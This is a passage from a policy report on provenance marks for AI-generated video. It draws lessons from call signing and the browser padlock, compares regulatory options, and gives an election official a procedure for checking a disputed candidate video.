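- **B:** the company knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to the number.
- **C:** the company knows only where the call entered its network.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can't order every foreign phone company to sign its calls, so it gave duties to the gateway provider, the first American company to receive a call from abroad. Since mid-2023, gateway providers have had to sign unsigned calls that display a US number. American companies also have to refuse calls that display a US number if they come directly from a foreign company that has not filed in an FCC database.

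A platform could do the same for video. When it receives an unmarked file, it could sign a record of which account uploaded the file and when, and state that it knows nothing about the file's earlier history. Bray's proposal for a credential naming the first uploader is similar. This approach needs no cooperation from the hostile state, and it would help the election official find the earliest copy of the candidate video. But naming the account could expose a witness, so users should be able to refuse to be named.

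The scheme's record is mixed. Signatures pass only between phone networks that use internet technology, and older equipment drops them, much as platforms strip credentials. In 2024, TransNexus, a telecoms software company, still found that well under half of calls arrived with a signature.

A signature is also only as reliable as the company that made it. The cloned Biden calls in New Hampshire displayed a number belonging to a local Democratic figure, and the phone company Lingo Telecom signed them at level A. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million to settle the FCC's case. The signature did not protect voters, but it showed the regulator which company had vouched for the calls and could be penalised.

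### The browser padlock

For years, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection. The padlock meant that outsiders couldn't read the traffic and that the site controlled the domain name shown. Many people thought it meant the site was honest.

Fraudsters could get the necessary certificates too, often for free. The security company PhishLabs found a padlock on about half of phishing sites in late 2018 and on 84% at the end of 2020. Google said in 2023 that nearly all phishing sites had one. Only 11% of participants in its 2021 research understood exactly what the padlock meant. Chrome replaced the icon with a neutral settings symbol in September 2023.

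Browsers still check certificates, and encryption still protects people. Google removed only a symbol that people mistook for a promise. Arizona's comparison of credentials to a "blue checkmark" encourages the same mistake. A platform should name the signer and what it signed, as in "Recorded with Pixel Camera, according to Google", rather than show a tick or the word "authentic".

A missing signal can justify a warning when its absence is itself a weakness, as with unencrypted websites. Chrome began marking all such sites "Not secure" in July 2018, when encryption already protected more than two-thirds of its traffic on Windows and Android. The warning was accurate for every site it marked. A missing credential is weaker grounds for a warning, because most videos without one are genuine.

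### Comparing the rules

The costs often fall on honest people who can't sign or whose marks someone misreads.

| Rule | What it gains | How a non-adopter gets round it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only strong positive results | Fewer misleading notices | Obtains a false credential, or stays unmarked | People whose genuine records fail after re-encoding |
| Label or demote unmarked content | Pressure on everyone to sign | Obtains a false credential | Witnesses and people with older devices |
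| Require marks from AI developers | Identifies careless users of mainstream tools | Runs an unmarked model, or removes the mark | Developers; people whose light edits trigger a label |
| Place duties on hosting sites | Makes unmarked models harder to find | Uses an old copy or a site beyond the law's reach | Hosts, researchers and small developers |
| Require platforms to keep and read marks | Puts existing marks in front of viewers | Strips the mark first, or uses another platform | Platforms; users whose metadata reveals too much |
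| Read foreign formats | Identifies more output from Chinese tools | Deletes or forges the label | Platforms; people whose real footage gets a false label |
| Have officials and broadcasters sign first | Exposes some impersonation | Attributes the fake to somebody else | The organisations that sign |

Young and colleagues advise showing the public only high-confidence results, which is a good default for platforms. Credentials with a revoked certificate or suspicious exclusions should not count as high-confidence, because the extra trust would help forgers.

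Demoting unmarked content would do the most harm. In the earlier example, where a tenth of honest people sign their posts and no fake has a mark, this would demote 810 genuine posts along with 100 fakes. A neutral label such as "No origin information" would do less harm, but if it appeared on almost every post, people would soon ignore it.

The best next step for lawmakers is to require platforms to read and keep marks, because the marks already exist and the companies are easy to find. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' September test, platforms missed 18 uploads that carried a readable mark. Catching all 18 would have raised the number of labelled uploads from 36 of 59 (61%) to 54 (92%).

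**Foreign formats.** Seven of those 18 missed uploads came from Kling and HappyHorse, which use China's label. Platforms could easily read this label, but it is also easy to forge, so they should present it as a claim in the file's metadata and let the uploader challenge it. Wrong labels were common even among TikTok's own COVID-19 warnings. Sekwenz cites a study in which 37% of the labelled videos examined contained only benign information.

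Rules that require developers to mark AI-generated content are worth keeping for ordinary users and for investigations that start from a watermark. Rules for sites that host models are weaker, because they mainly change which models are easiest to find. Lawmakers should direct enforcement first at popular ready-to-use tools, and give researchers a way to share models for testing.

Officials and broadcasters can act without waiting for a law or for hostile states to cooperate. An election office, for example, can announce a date from which it will sign every video it publishes, keep a public list of its accounts, and check old files each year for expired certificates. Broadcasters can do the same, leaving out details that would endanger their crews.

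### What the official does about the candidate video

The official has until evening, and some checks depend on other people, so the calls should start before the technical work.

1. **Get the best copy.** Ask whoever first posted the video for the original file, by email or cloud storage and not a messaging app. Save every version with a note of where it came from.
2. **Find the earliest post.** Record the account's age, its stated location and which accounts shared the video first.
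3. **Call people who could know.** Ask the campaign, the contractor and the owner of the room whether the meeting took place, and ask for other recordings. If the video claims to come from a newsroom, call that newsroom.
4. **Read the marks.** Run two validators on the original file, check whether anyone has revoked the certificate, and read the list of excluded bytes. Then use the available AI detectors and look for China's metadata label.
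5. **Search for older material.** Look for earlier versions of the pictures and the sound.

The result of step 4 decides what the official can say about the file, and the other steps decide whether to say more.

| Result | What the official does | What the official says |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted capture credential that matches the file and passes the extra checks | Finds out who makes the app, asks to examine the phone, and looks for signs of staging or screen filming | "The file has a valid signature stating that [app] recorded it. We have not confirmed what the video shows." |
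| Valid signature from a signer not on the trust list | Contacts the signer and treats the record as unconfirmed | "The file names a source that we have not been able to confirm." |
| AI mark | Asks the company behind the tool what the mark means, and checks whether AI changed the whole scene or a detail | "The file carries a mark indicating that an AI tool made or altered some of it. We are checking which parts." |
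| AI mark and capture credential together | Gives the file to a forensic examiner and looks for AI features in the camera | "The file contains conflicting information about its origin." |
| Broken credential | Gets an earlier copy and reads the specific error | "This copy does not match its origin record. Ordinary processing can cause this." |
| No readable mark | Relies on witnesses, other recordings and the history of the posts | "The file does not show where it came from. Many genuine videos have no origin record." |

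The official should keep the statement brief, leave out the clip and say when the next update will come. If the newsroom named in the video denies making it, or a search finds an older interview with different audio, the official can announce this and explain how others can check it.

If the evidence remains unclear by evening, the official should say so, even if both campaigns want a verdict. The police or prosecutors should determine whether the candidate agreed to take a bribe, because they can seize the phone and question the people in the room. The election authority should send them every copy it has saved, along with the validators' reports.
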